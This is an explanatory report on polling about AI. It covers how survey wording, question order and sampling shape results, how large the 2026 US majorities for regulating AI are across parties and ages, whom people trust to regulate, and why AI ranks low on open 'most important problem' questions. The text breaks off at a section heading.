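# Public support for AI regulation and the low priority of existential risk: what surveys show and how question wording changes the results

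## What do polls about AI measure?

Polls about artificial intelligence (AI) measure how people feel about the technology, what they expect from it and what they want governments to do about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Some poll questions concern regulation, meaning legal rules on how companies build, test, sell or use AI systems. Others concern existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

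In autumn 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* found that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series for September 2026, only 1% named computers or technology as the most important problem facing the country. (Gallup's table has no separate row for AI, so the 1% is a rough stand-in.) Both figures can be accurate because Navigator asked people to judge a policy, while Gallup asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem.

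### Support, worry, likelihood, salience and action

A poll about AI can measure how much people support a policy, how worried they are, how likely they think an outcome is, how prominent the issue is in their minds, or how willing they are to act. Press reports often call all of these "concern about AI", although a person can score high on one and low on another.

Support for regulation is the easiest to measure. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) asked US adults whether various industries should face more regulation, less, or no change. For AI, 59% wanted much more and another 20% somewhat more. YouGov showed each person 25 industries and did not ask for a ranking, so respondents could support tighter rules for AI without having to choose between it and other industries, such as health insurance and social media.

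How worried people say they are about AI depends heavily on what the pollster asks about. In a Fox News poll in late 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

Judged likelihood is a belief about what will happen. A pollster might ask, "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next fifty years?" The answer may not match how worried someone is, since people can expect a bad outcome without worrying about it, and nervous flyers dread a crash they think very unlikely. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey from May 2023 in which 64% of adults expected automation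 to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 14% worried about their own current job.

An issue's salience is how much it is on people's minds and affects their political choices, as distinct from what they think about it. The standard measure is Gallup's most important problem question. *Question Wording*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, gives it as "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" Gallup accepts more than one answer, but a voter who cares a good deal about AI and a little more about rent and immigration may never mention AI. A score of 1% therefore shows where AI ranks among issues, but is little evidence of how strongly the other 99% feel about it.

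Willingness to act is the hardest thing to measure with a survey. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls by a consumer advocacy group that favors regulation, includes a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. This is a stated preference about a hypothetical candidate with no other positions, a choice voters don't get on a real ballot. A donation or a call to a legislator would be better evidence of willingness to act. Dreksler and colleagues separate what people think about AI from how they feel and how they act, and found that the vast majority of questions in their database concern thoughts, so pollsters know much less about what people would do.

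A pollster could accurately report the same person as part of a large majority for AI regulation or as a voter for whom AI is not an issue. For example, a retired bus driver in Ohio might think AI will put many people out of work and want the government to make companies test their systems before release. But she might not be especially worried, since she no longer works herself. She might also name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem and vote based on health care.

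### How pollsters ask

Respondents answer open questions in their own words and closed questions by choosing from a list, and the list affects the result. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from the 2008 presidential election, when Pew asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. When Pew offered five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% named it when there was no list. In the open version, 43% gave an answer that was not among the five, compared with 8% of those who heard the list.

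The same thing happens with AI. In October 2026, Navigator Research gave people a list of issues and asked which five the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% included AI. That is higher than Gallup's 1% partly because the list reminded people of AI and partly because they could pick five issues. Open questions are better for finding out what is already on people's minds, while closed questions show how people rank a subject once it is raised.

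Agree/disagree items have a different weakness called acquiescence, which is some people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Pew Research Center notes that it is more common among people with less education or less information, and stronger when an interviewer is present. Acquiescence can push a result up or down, depending on the direction of the statement. In one 2023 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 82% of US voters agreed that tech executives cannot be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves, and acquiescence may have inflated that number. In a 2022 survey across many countries, 71% disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". Acquiescence would have lowered that number, so 71% is, if anything, too low.

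Pew's remedy is the forced-choice question, which asks respondents to pick between stated alternatives instead of approving or rejecting one. The pollster still chooses the alternatives. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. When the alternative was a ban on more powerful systems, they preferred standards by 66% to 21%. Quoting only "78% want standards" omits the alternative that respondents were offered.

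Framing means the facts, arguments and words that a pollster puts around the subject of a question. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found 68% in favor of military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq and 25% against. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43% were in favor and 48% against. Neither version is neutral, since a war has costs whether or not the pollster mentions them. The writer of a push question loads it with one side's claims to get a particular answer. Where framing ends and pushing begins is a matter of judgment, but Public Citizen's candidate item leans toward a push question because it gives a reason for regulating and none against.

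Researchers measure the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment. They randomly assign respondents to different wordings, so the groups differ only by chance, and any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. In a 2005 Pew experiment, 51% favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favored letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide".

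### Samples and margins of error

In a probability sample, such as Gallup's random telephone samples, everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually online for a small reward. The pollster then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Opt-in polls are cheap and fast, and they supply a large share of the current polling figures on AI.

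The margin of error describes how far a result from a random sample is likely to stray from the result of asking everybody. At the usual 95% confidence level the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such samples would give a share within 3.1 points of the true figure. The margin is smaller for shares near 0% or 100%. At a share of 1% it is only about 0.6 points, though that is more than half of the share. The rise in Gallup's table from under 0.5% in July 2026 to 1% in August could therefore be due to chance.

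Poll estimates for small groups are much less certain. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives a margin of error of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200, which matters when a press release breaks an AI poll down by party, age and sex. Weighting also widens the margin. Gallup reports 4 points for a sample of 1,001 adults, compared with 3.1 without weighting.

This arithmetic does not strictly apply to opt-in polls, as AAPOR states. Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* (2018) explains that without random selection, the margin has to rest on assumptions about what other samples of the same kind would look like. Pollsters often report one anyway. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, for example, used respondents from an opt-in panel and reported a margin of 3.1 points. Even with a perfect random sample, the formula covers only chance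 differences between samples. It leaves out the effects of people refusing to take part and of question wording, which in polls about AI can easily matter more than the sample. AAPOR's *Building trust through more realistic expectations* argues that published margins are too low because they omit these sources of error.

### Wording, order and weakly held opinions

A question order effect is a change in answers caused by earlier questions. In October 2003, Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans favored legal agreements giving gay and lesbian couples the rights of married couples, but 45% did when a question about same-sex marriage came first. The order hardly changed answers about marriage itself. Five years later, 78% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88% were when they had just rated President George W. Bush. Bush's own rating was about the same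 in either position. In both cases, the order changed answers to the vaguer question much more than answers to the one on which people probably had a settled view.

Question order can also bias the answers to an open question. People are much more likely to mention a subject if they have just answered closed questions about it, so Pew puts its open questions near the start of the interview. If a pollster asked people to name the country's main problem after twenty questions on AI, a lot more than 1% would name AI.

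Changing a single word can also change the results. In an experiment by Donald Rugg, published in 1941, one group was asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing the speeches is logically the same as forbidding them. But as Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* recounts, far more people would "not allow" them than would "forbid" them, perhaps because "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Poll questions about banning or licensing AI systems are prone to the same effect.

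The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that many people answer survey questions without having an opinion, to be polite to the interviewer. This would explain why answers are so easy to move. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides, but the totals barely changed. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, although the match should have got worse with time if people had been changing their minds. On one question, about the role of government in housing and electric power, the data fitted a model in which a minority had firm opinions and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin.

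In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe asking Americans about bills so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them. A sizeable minority offered an opinion anyway, though far fewer did so when "don't know" was an explicit option. Many of those who gave an opinion seem to have guessed from the title what the bill was about and answered from their general outlook, rather than picking at random.

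In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller gave a more charitable explanation for that sort of observation. He argued that most people hold a mix of conflicting considerations about a political subject and answer from whichever come to mind first, which depends partly on the question's wording and the questions before it. The answer is a real sample of what the person thinks, but another day's sample may differ. Critics of Converse had already offered a third explanation, that much of the instability comes from vague questions and people's underlying views are steadier than their answers.

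On these accounts, people who have thought little about a subject have few considerations to draw on, so whatever the pollster supplies should strongly influence their answers. Chung, Trollip and colleagues (2022), in *Putting Things in Context*, tested this for the polling company HarrisX with 12,053 American adults and four little-known topics. Respondents saw either no background information or a neutral, positive or negative version. Without any background, 45% supported the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 46% did not know. Support rose to 69% with neutral background and to 60% with negative background. For regulation of blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, support rose from 28% to 41% with neutral information and 37% with negative. Negative information increased opposition, as one would expect, only for plant-based meat. The researchers acknowledge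 that their positive and negative texts may not have been equally strong, so the finding that negative information can raise support needs replication, but the effect of giving people any information at all is much clearer.

Strong opinions are not reliably more resistant than weak ones to changes in question wording or order. Schuman, Presser and Jacob Ludwig found in 1981 that question order changed answers even on abortion. In 1988, Jon Krosnick and Schuman reviewed a large set of wording experiments and found that, for most types of effect, people who called their opinion strong or important were about as easy to shift as everyone else.

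Public opinion about AI in 2026 is partly settled. Only 8% of YouGov's respondents were unsure whether AI needed more regulation, against 20% for cryptocurrency, so few people now lack an answer to the basic question. But Navigator Research found that 26% were equally hopeful and anxious, and Zaller's theory predicts that wording matters when people have mixed feelings. General support for regulation is therefore likely to be fairly steady, and answers about licensing schemes or the chance of extinction much less so. A national average can also completely hide what researchers call issue publics, the small groups who care intensely about one subject and are hard to sway. Zaller later wrote that his book had neglected these groups.

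### Who polls on AI

Academic centers usually publish their methods in detail, and their reputations depend on those methods being sound. Their samples are not always random, however. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), for example, used an online nonprobability sample with demographic quotas. Academics also need findings that interest journals and funders, and they work slowly.

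Media organizations want newsworthy results. Fox News guards against suspicion of bias by having a Democratic and a Republican firm run its surveys together, as it did for the May 2026 poll in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). Commercial pollsters such as YouGov and Gallup use public surveys partly to advertise their accuracy to paying clients. Commercial pollsters also work for other institutions. For example, MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes an AI survey that two Harris companies ran for a Harvard research center.

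Advocacy groups poll to persuade. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for government oversight of AI, and strong majorities for safety standards help it make its case to legislators. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) wants to keep AI laws from restricting what people may say or read, and its questions reflect that aim. A research lab at Dartmouth College conducts FIRE's survey, so advocacy and academic polling can overlap. AI companies and their trade associations also commission opinion research. They stand to gain from evidence that the public fears losing jobs or technological leadership to overregulation, or that it would accept preemption, a federal law that bars US states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.

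A sponsor with an interest in the outcome can usually present favorable results without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask, which arguments to put in them and which results to put in the press release. More elaborate questions leave more room for this. The sponsor seems to matter little when the question is simply whether government should do more to regulate AI. In a poll in Public Citizen's collection, 77% of voters said it should, and YouGov, which was not campaigning on the issue, found 79%.

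## How large is the majority for regulating AI?

In most national polls in 2026, between about 60% and 80% of Americans favored regulating AI, or regulating it more than the government does now. Only about one in ten wanted less regulation or thought the government had already done too much. The results vary mainly because the polls asked about several different opinions.

### The main polls of 2026

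Navigator Research, a project run by progressive pollsters, asked the most direct question. In October, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was up six points from December 2025, when it surveyed 1,000 registered voters. Chance alone could produce a difference of about four points between two random samples of that size, so the rise is probably real. The December answer option was worded one-sidedly, as more regulation "to limit its potential negative impact on society".

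Researchers at two universities asked whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 68% of adults said in June and July that it had done too little, 22% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. The center had found 65% for "too little" in February and March, but a change that small could be due to chance. In October, a climate journalism center at the University of Southern California found 76% for "too little", according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026).

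A survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll specified who would regulate AI, and 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it, MediaPost reports. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half the voters in a September poll said AI was moving too fast. That poll was for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry opposed when he ran for Congress. His group had an interest in a high number because Bores wants the Democratic Party to agree on a position on AI (Gioino, 2026, *'Give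 the American people a say in how AI develops'*).

| Pollster or sponsor | When (2026) | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research (progressive) | October | National sample | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (academic) | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adults | Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 68% too little, 8% too much |
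| USC (academic) | October | 2,980 adults | Whether government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% too little |
| AP-NORC (media and academic) | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris (academic and commercial) | Reported October 2 | Voters | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favor |
| Bores's group (advocacy) | September | 1,502 registered voters | Speed of AI development | Half said too fast |

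Rasmussen Reports, a firm whose polls conservatives often cite, found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). That is close to Navigator's result, although the two firms have very different political audiences. An October Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), also found that most voters wanted the government to write new rules.

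### Why the figures differ

Wanting more regulation and thinking the government has done too little are nearly the same opinion, and the two questions got similar results. In Navigator's survey, 66% took this view and 12% took the opposite view. In Annenberg's, the split was 68% to 8%. In each survey, a little over a fifth of people took neither side.

USC's figure is eight points higher than Annenberg's, which is harder to explain. Both surveys used national panels and asked almost the same question, and the gap is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of that size. Opinion may have changed between July and October. The USC researchers were also studying data centers and trust in large technology companies, and questions on those subjects could have made respondents more critical if they came first.

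Opinions about the speed of AI development are separate from opinions about regulation. Someone might think AI is moving too fast but expect any law to make things worse, or be happy with the pace but want companies to be liable for harm. The results on speed also vary quite a lot. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports 65% in a poll for The Economist that ended on June 1. But Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found 57% in March, and Bores's group found about half.

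Differences in samples or exact wording are more likely to explain the gap between the polls than the "not sure" option. That option drew 15% in Blue Rose's poll and 16% in Pew's, yet "too quickly" got six points more in Pew's. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" is 75% for Pew, 74% for YouGov, 67% for Blue Rose and 65% for AP-NORC, so the polls still differ by ten points. The sponsor's interest doesn't explain the gap either, since the lowest figure came from the group that campaigns on the issue.

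Harvard CAPS/Harris asked about a particular institution and used the word "bipartisan", which is attractive in a country tired of party conflict. Support for an agency looks much weaker when people can choose among several bodies. Navigator asked people to pick the three they would most trust to regulate AI, and only 33% included a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. The two results are compatible, because a voter can approve of an agency when it is the only option mentioned and still prefer something else.

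The majority can also shrink to a plurality. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 41% of Americans said federal AI regulation would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Much of the uncertainty is probably due to the difficulty of predicting how future rules will turn out. But 27% is two or three times the share that called for less regulation in Navigator's poll or said "too much" in Annenberg's. Some people who want more rules than exist today apparently expect Congress or federal agencies to go too far.

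### Party, age and use of AI

People in both parties support regulation, though not at equal rates. The table also includes a Vanderbilt University poll, described in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October | More regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little | 80% | 61% | 58% |
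| USC, October | Government is doing too little | 86% | 72% | 68% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | – | 54% |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Vanderbilt, March | Favor regulating AI | 56% | – | 61% |

Every figure in the table is a majority. Democrats are usually the most supportive, leading Republicans by 13 to 22 points on questions about whether AI needs more regulation or has too little, but Vanderbilt found slightly more support among Republicans. Its question may have put off Democrats who want AI regulated, because it seems to give the job to the Trump administration. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) supports this explanation, as it found that by February Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

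The gap between the parties may be growing. Between December 2025 and October 2026, support for more regulation in Navigator's polls rose by 11 points among Democrats, four among independents and two among Republicans, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from four points to 13. Annenberg's data show no such increase. The gap was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer, a difference well within the margin of error. More polls with unchanged wording would show whether the parties are diverging.

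The figures for independents are the least reliable. Annenberg interviewed only 157 of them in the summer, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. The figures also depend on who is counted as an independent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 72% of independents said in the spring that the government had done too little. The center's August report gives 61% for the same survey, probably because it counts people who did not state a party as independents.

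Agreement between the parties weakens when a question names a politician. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it is much larger than the gap on whether the government has done too little.

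The parties also want regulation for partly different reasons. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

Age makes little difference. In Annenberg's summer survey, the share saying "too little" was 74% among people under 30, 64% among those aged 30 to 49, 67% among those aged 50 to 64 and 70% among older people. USC found 74% for Generation Z and Millennials and 79% for older generations. The polls seem to conflict on the pace of AI. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60, whereas YouGov found adults under 45 more likely than older adults to call the pace about right, by 28% to 18%. Annenberg's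 figures suggest that people in their thirties and early forties may be the most relaxed about AI, which would make adults under 45 look relaxed as a group even if the youngest are not.

Most people who use AI a lot also want more regulation. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they love the technology wanted more. In USC's survey, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little, compared with 76% of people who never use AI and 84% of those who use it less than monthly. In the spring, Annenberg found one group without a majority for more regulation, the few people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive. Of these, 53% said the current level was about right and 43% said the government had done too little.

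### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Americans agree much less about who should regulate AI. In Navigator's October poll, where people could pick three bodies from a list, 48% chose independent experts from outside the government and the AI industry. AI companies and an international organization came next after the new federal agency, at 21% each. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list.

Fox News got a very different ranking in December 2025 when it asked voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by the states with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. Those four choices leave out independent experts, who are attractive partly because they have no record in the role. The industry also led with only 28% of a closely split vote, so the result doesn't show much enthusiasm for self-regulation.

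People also want experts because they have little trust in the alternatives. In USC's survey, 71% did not trust large technology companies at all to serve society's interests when developing data centers, and 59% said the same of the national government. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Rasmussen, by contrast, reported a significant Democratic advantage. Offering "neither" as an option can hide a modest lean toward one party, because people who would pick a side if pressed don't have to.

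The public clearly leans toward the federal government over the states to lead on regulating AI, but many people have no view. When Annenberg asked in the spring which should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. Only 1% had been unsure whether the government had done enough, so many people who are confident that they want more regulation have no firm idea of where it should come from. The result is also weak evidence about support for preemption, since people can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to stop states from acting.

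### "Careful management", 2018 to 2023

Researchers have asked about a much milder statement for longer. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) asked 2,000 American adults how far they agreed with a statement from a 2017 European Union survey. They randomly assigned each person a version saying that AI, robots, or both "require careful management". Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, with no detectable difference between versions.

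Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Survey Results*, repeated the AI version in January and February 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. Among 4,000 Americans, 91% agreed, compared with 83% in 2018 by their calculation. In ten European countries, including Britain, 92% agreed. In the 2017 survey, 88% of respondents across the EU had agreed with a statement that covered AI and robots together.

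Almost everybody agrees that a powerful technology needs careful management, and the researchers note that the question "invites consent". The tendency to agree should have inflated the 2018 and 2023 figures by similar amounts, however, so the increase is better evidence than either figure alone. Most of the increase may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time, since agreement in the United States rose by eight points while "don't know" fell by six. The share who "totally" agreed rose much more, from 52% to 71%, and is the more useful number because it still had room to grow.

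The 91% shows that very few people wanted AI left entirely alone. It doesn't show support for laws, because companies can manage a technology carefully too. Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI. The 91% also doesn't show hostility to the technology. In the same 2018 survey, 41% supported developing AI and only 22% opposed it, so most people who wanted careful management cannot have opposed it.

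More direct questions show a rise in support for regulation since then. Public Citizen lists a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a similar poll a year earlier. That was the highest share for any of the 40 industries YouGov asked about. By 2026, YouGov's figure was 79%, although it had changed the list of industries. These polls are better evidence of growing demand for government action than the careful-management series, because YouGov asked specifically about regulation and let respondents say that an industry already has enough.

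### Britain, the European Union and other countries

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI rules, found 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes the 89% as the share who called independent regulation important, which is easier to agree with than a proposal that has to compete with others. It also reports that 84% worried about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Few people would welcome that, so the 84% is weak evidence of what they believe the government is doing. The 89% doesn't show that the British support regulation more than the Americans surveyed, 74% of whom supported a bipartisan agency.

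In April 2025, AlgoSoc, a Dutch academic research program, asked 6,961 people in Denmark, the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa, Japan and the United States the same questions, which makes the countries easier to compare. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that respondents in all six countries tended to reject the idea that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. They wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, cannot explain the first result because respondents tended to disagree.

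The same respondents agreed that only high-risk AI systems should be regulated. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach, putting its heaviest duties on uses such as hiring and policing. A person who holds both views would count as a supporter of regulation in nearly any poll but might oppose a law that covered every chatbot. AlgoSoc also found that many people were ambivalent about how to regulate AI.

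People in all six countries put human rights first when asked to choose three things that AI rules should protect. Brazilians, South Africans, Japanese and Americans ranked economic well-being above national security, while the Danes and the Dutch did the reverse.

Trust in regulators varies more. Stanford HAI reports that 76% of people in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed. It also cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% the United States and 27% China. High trust doesn't necessarily mean demand for more rules, because Indonesians who trust their government may be content with whatever it decides, while many Americans want more regulation from institutions they trust little.

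### How secure is the majority, and what is it for?

Question wording is very unlikely to account for the direction of American opinion. When Pew added a mention of casualties to its 2003 question about war in Iraq, support fell by 25 points. Even if a different wording moved 25 points from "more" to "less" in Navigator's October poll, "more" would still lead by 41% to 37%. The finding that the parties agree is also fairly secure, because it appears in polls by progressive, academic and commercial organizations.

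It is much less clear which rules people have in mind. Annenberg's respondents most often expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%) over the next ten years. Someone who asks for "more regulation" may be thinking of any of these, or of electricity prices near a data center. Supporters of a law on testing the most powerful systems therefore can't assume that all of these people would back it.

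The general questions also don't mention the possible downsides of regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research, and some of them might hesitate to support a rule if they thought it would delay new treatments. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May that asked voters to weigh protecting the public interest against promoting innovation, and most put the public interest first. But that trade-off is more abstract than a higher bill or a lost job.

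These questions also don't measure how much regulation matters to people compared with other things they want from the government. In the same Fox News poll, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. But in the September poll for Bores's group, voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

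## How high does AI rank among political issues?

AI ranks near the bottom when Americans name the country's biggest problem and around the middle when they can choose several priorities from a list. Its rank depends mostly on whether the pollster mentions AI and how many issues people can pick.

### Gallup's open question

The strictest test is Gallup's (2026) monthly telephone question about the most important problem facing the country. In July, 28% of 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 11% the cost of living. Under 0.5%, or fewer than six people, gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology". The figure was also under 0.5% in May and June, and Gallup reports 1% for August and September.

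Gallup sorts, or "codes", the answers under headings before counting them. The answer "artificial intelligence" presumably counts under computers and technology, but "there won't be any jobs left for my kids" probably counts under "Unemployment/Jobs", even if AI is the reason for the worry. The technology heading could also be too broad to measure concern about AI, since it might include complaints about smartphones or social media.

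However, the jobs heading can't include many people worried about AI's effect on work, because only 1% to 3% of people named jobs between January and July 2026. Even if all of them had been thinking of AI, the AI and jobs headings together would have totaled about 3% at most. Immigration never fell below 8% in the same months.

A bigger limitation is that most people name only one problem, so the survey doesn't count any concern about AI further down their list. The July percentages add up to 133%, which means at least two-thirds of respondents gave only one answer.

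Answers to the question change quickly when an issue reaches the top of people's minds, but mentions of AI have not jumped the way mentions of other issues have. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 5% in March and 8% in April. Mentions of immigration doubled from 10% in January to 20% in February, then fell back to 11% by April.

### Easier open questions

In its *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 1,793 adults, half of its sample, which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates in their district talk about. People answered in their own words, and 2% named technology or AI. The same share named crime, compared with 1% each for education and the environment and 27% for the economy. Another 27% were unsure or gave no answer, so among people who named an issue, the share for technology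 and AI was closer to 3%.

A voter might want to hear more about AI without thinking it is the country's worst problem, for example because she doesn't know where her local candidates stand. That should make Pew's figure higher than Gallup's, but the difference is only about a point. Registered voters don't seem to be much more focused on AI than other adults. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer given by at least 4% of registered voters, and AI is not on the list.

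Few people mention AI even when they can give several answers. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Only 27 people, or 3% of those who answered, named a problem in the combined category of technology, social media and AI, compared with 44% for immigration, 21% for health care reform and 12% for the environment. Because respondents could list AI alongside concerns such as the cost of living, AI probably wasn't among the first problems that came to mind for most of the other 97%.

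The jobs category is larger in this poll, and more worries about AI could be counted there. According to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a report on the same survey, software sorted the answers and a human coder checked them. Jobs or unemployment came up in 14% of responses, compared with 11% in each of the two previous years. AI might explain some of that three-point increase, but the increase could also be due to chance. Among independents the share rose from 14% to 23%, but the margin of error for that group is about nine points.

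### Choosing from a list

Even when a survey lists AI as an option, few people choose it if they can pick only one issue. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. Housing also got 1%, while government corruption got 15%.

Voter surveys published by the news outlet Puck and the polling firm Echelon Insights had similar results. In Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% chose AI from 16 issues as the biggest facing the country. The same question got 1% for AI in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 2% again in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). All three surveys then asked for the second biggest issue, and each time 4% named AI as one of the two. In July that put AI ahead of abortion,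 gun rights and education, at 2% each, but behind the environment at 6%, crime at 8% and the cost of living at 45%.

These voters chose from a list that included "artificial intelligence." Most picked another issue because they thought it was more important, not because they had forgotten about AI.

Listing AI as an option has more effect when people can choose several issues. In December 2025, Navigator Research asked registered voters to choose from a list five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, and 7% included AI. AP-NORC's poll that month also allowed five answers but gave no list, and 3% gave an answer in a category that covered both AI and social media. The surveys also differed in wording and in whom they interviewed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that listing AI about doubles the share of people who mention it.

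An issue can gain from a list only if the list includes it. A split-sample experiment in Pew's July survey shows how much this matters. The other half of the sample, 1,761 adults, got the same question about congressional candidates with a list of five issues that did not include AI.

| Issue | Own words | List of five |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
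| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |

In the open-ended version, more people named AI than education, and half as many named AI as health care. In the closed version, health care's share was 15 points higher and education's was four points higher, while AI was not reported separately. People could write in another issue, but only 8% did, and any who wrote "AI" are included in the 3% that Pew Research Center labeled "something else". A journalist who saw only the closed version might conclude that voters care about education and not about AI.

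AI's rank is hard to trace over several years because pollsters have only recently begun to include AI in their lists of issues. Navigator's surveys of competitive districts, for example, first listed it in May 2026.

### Rating AI on its own

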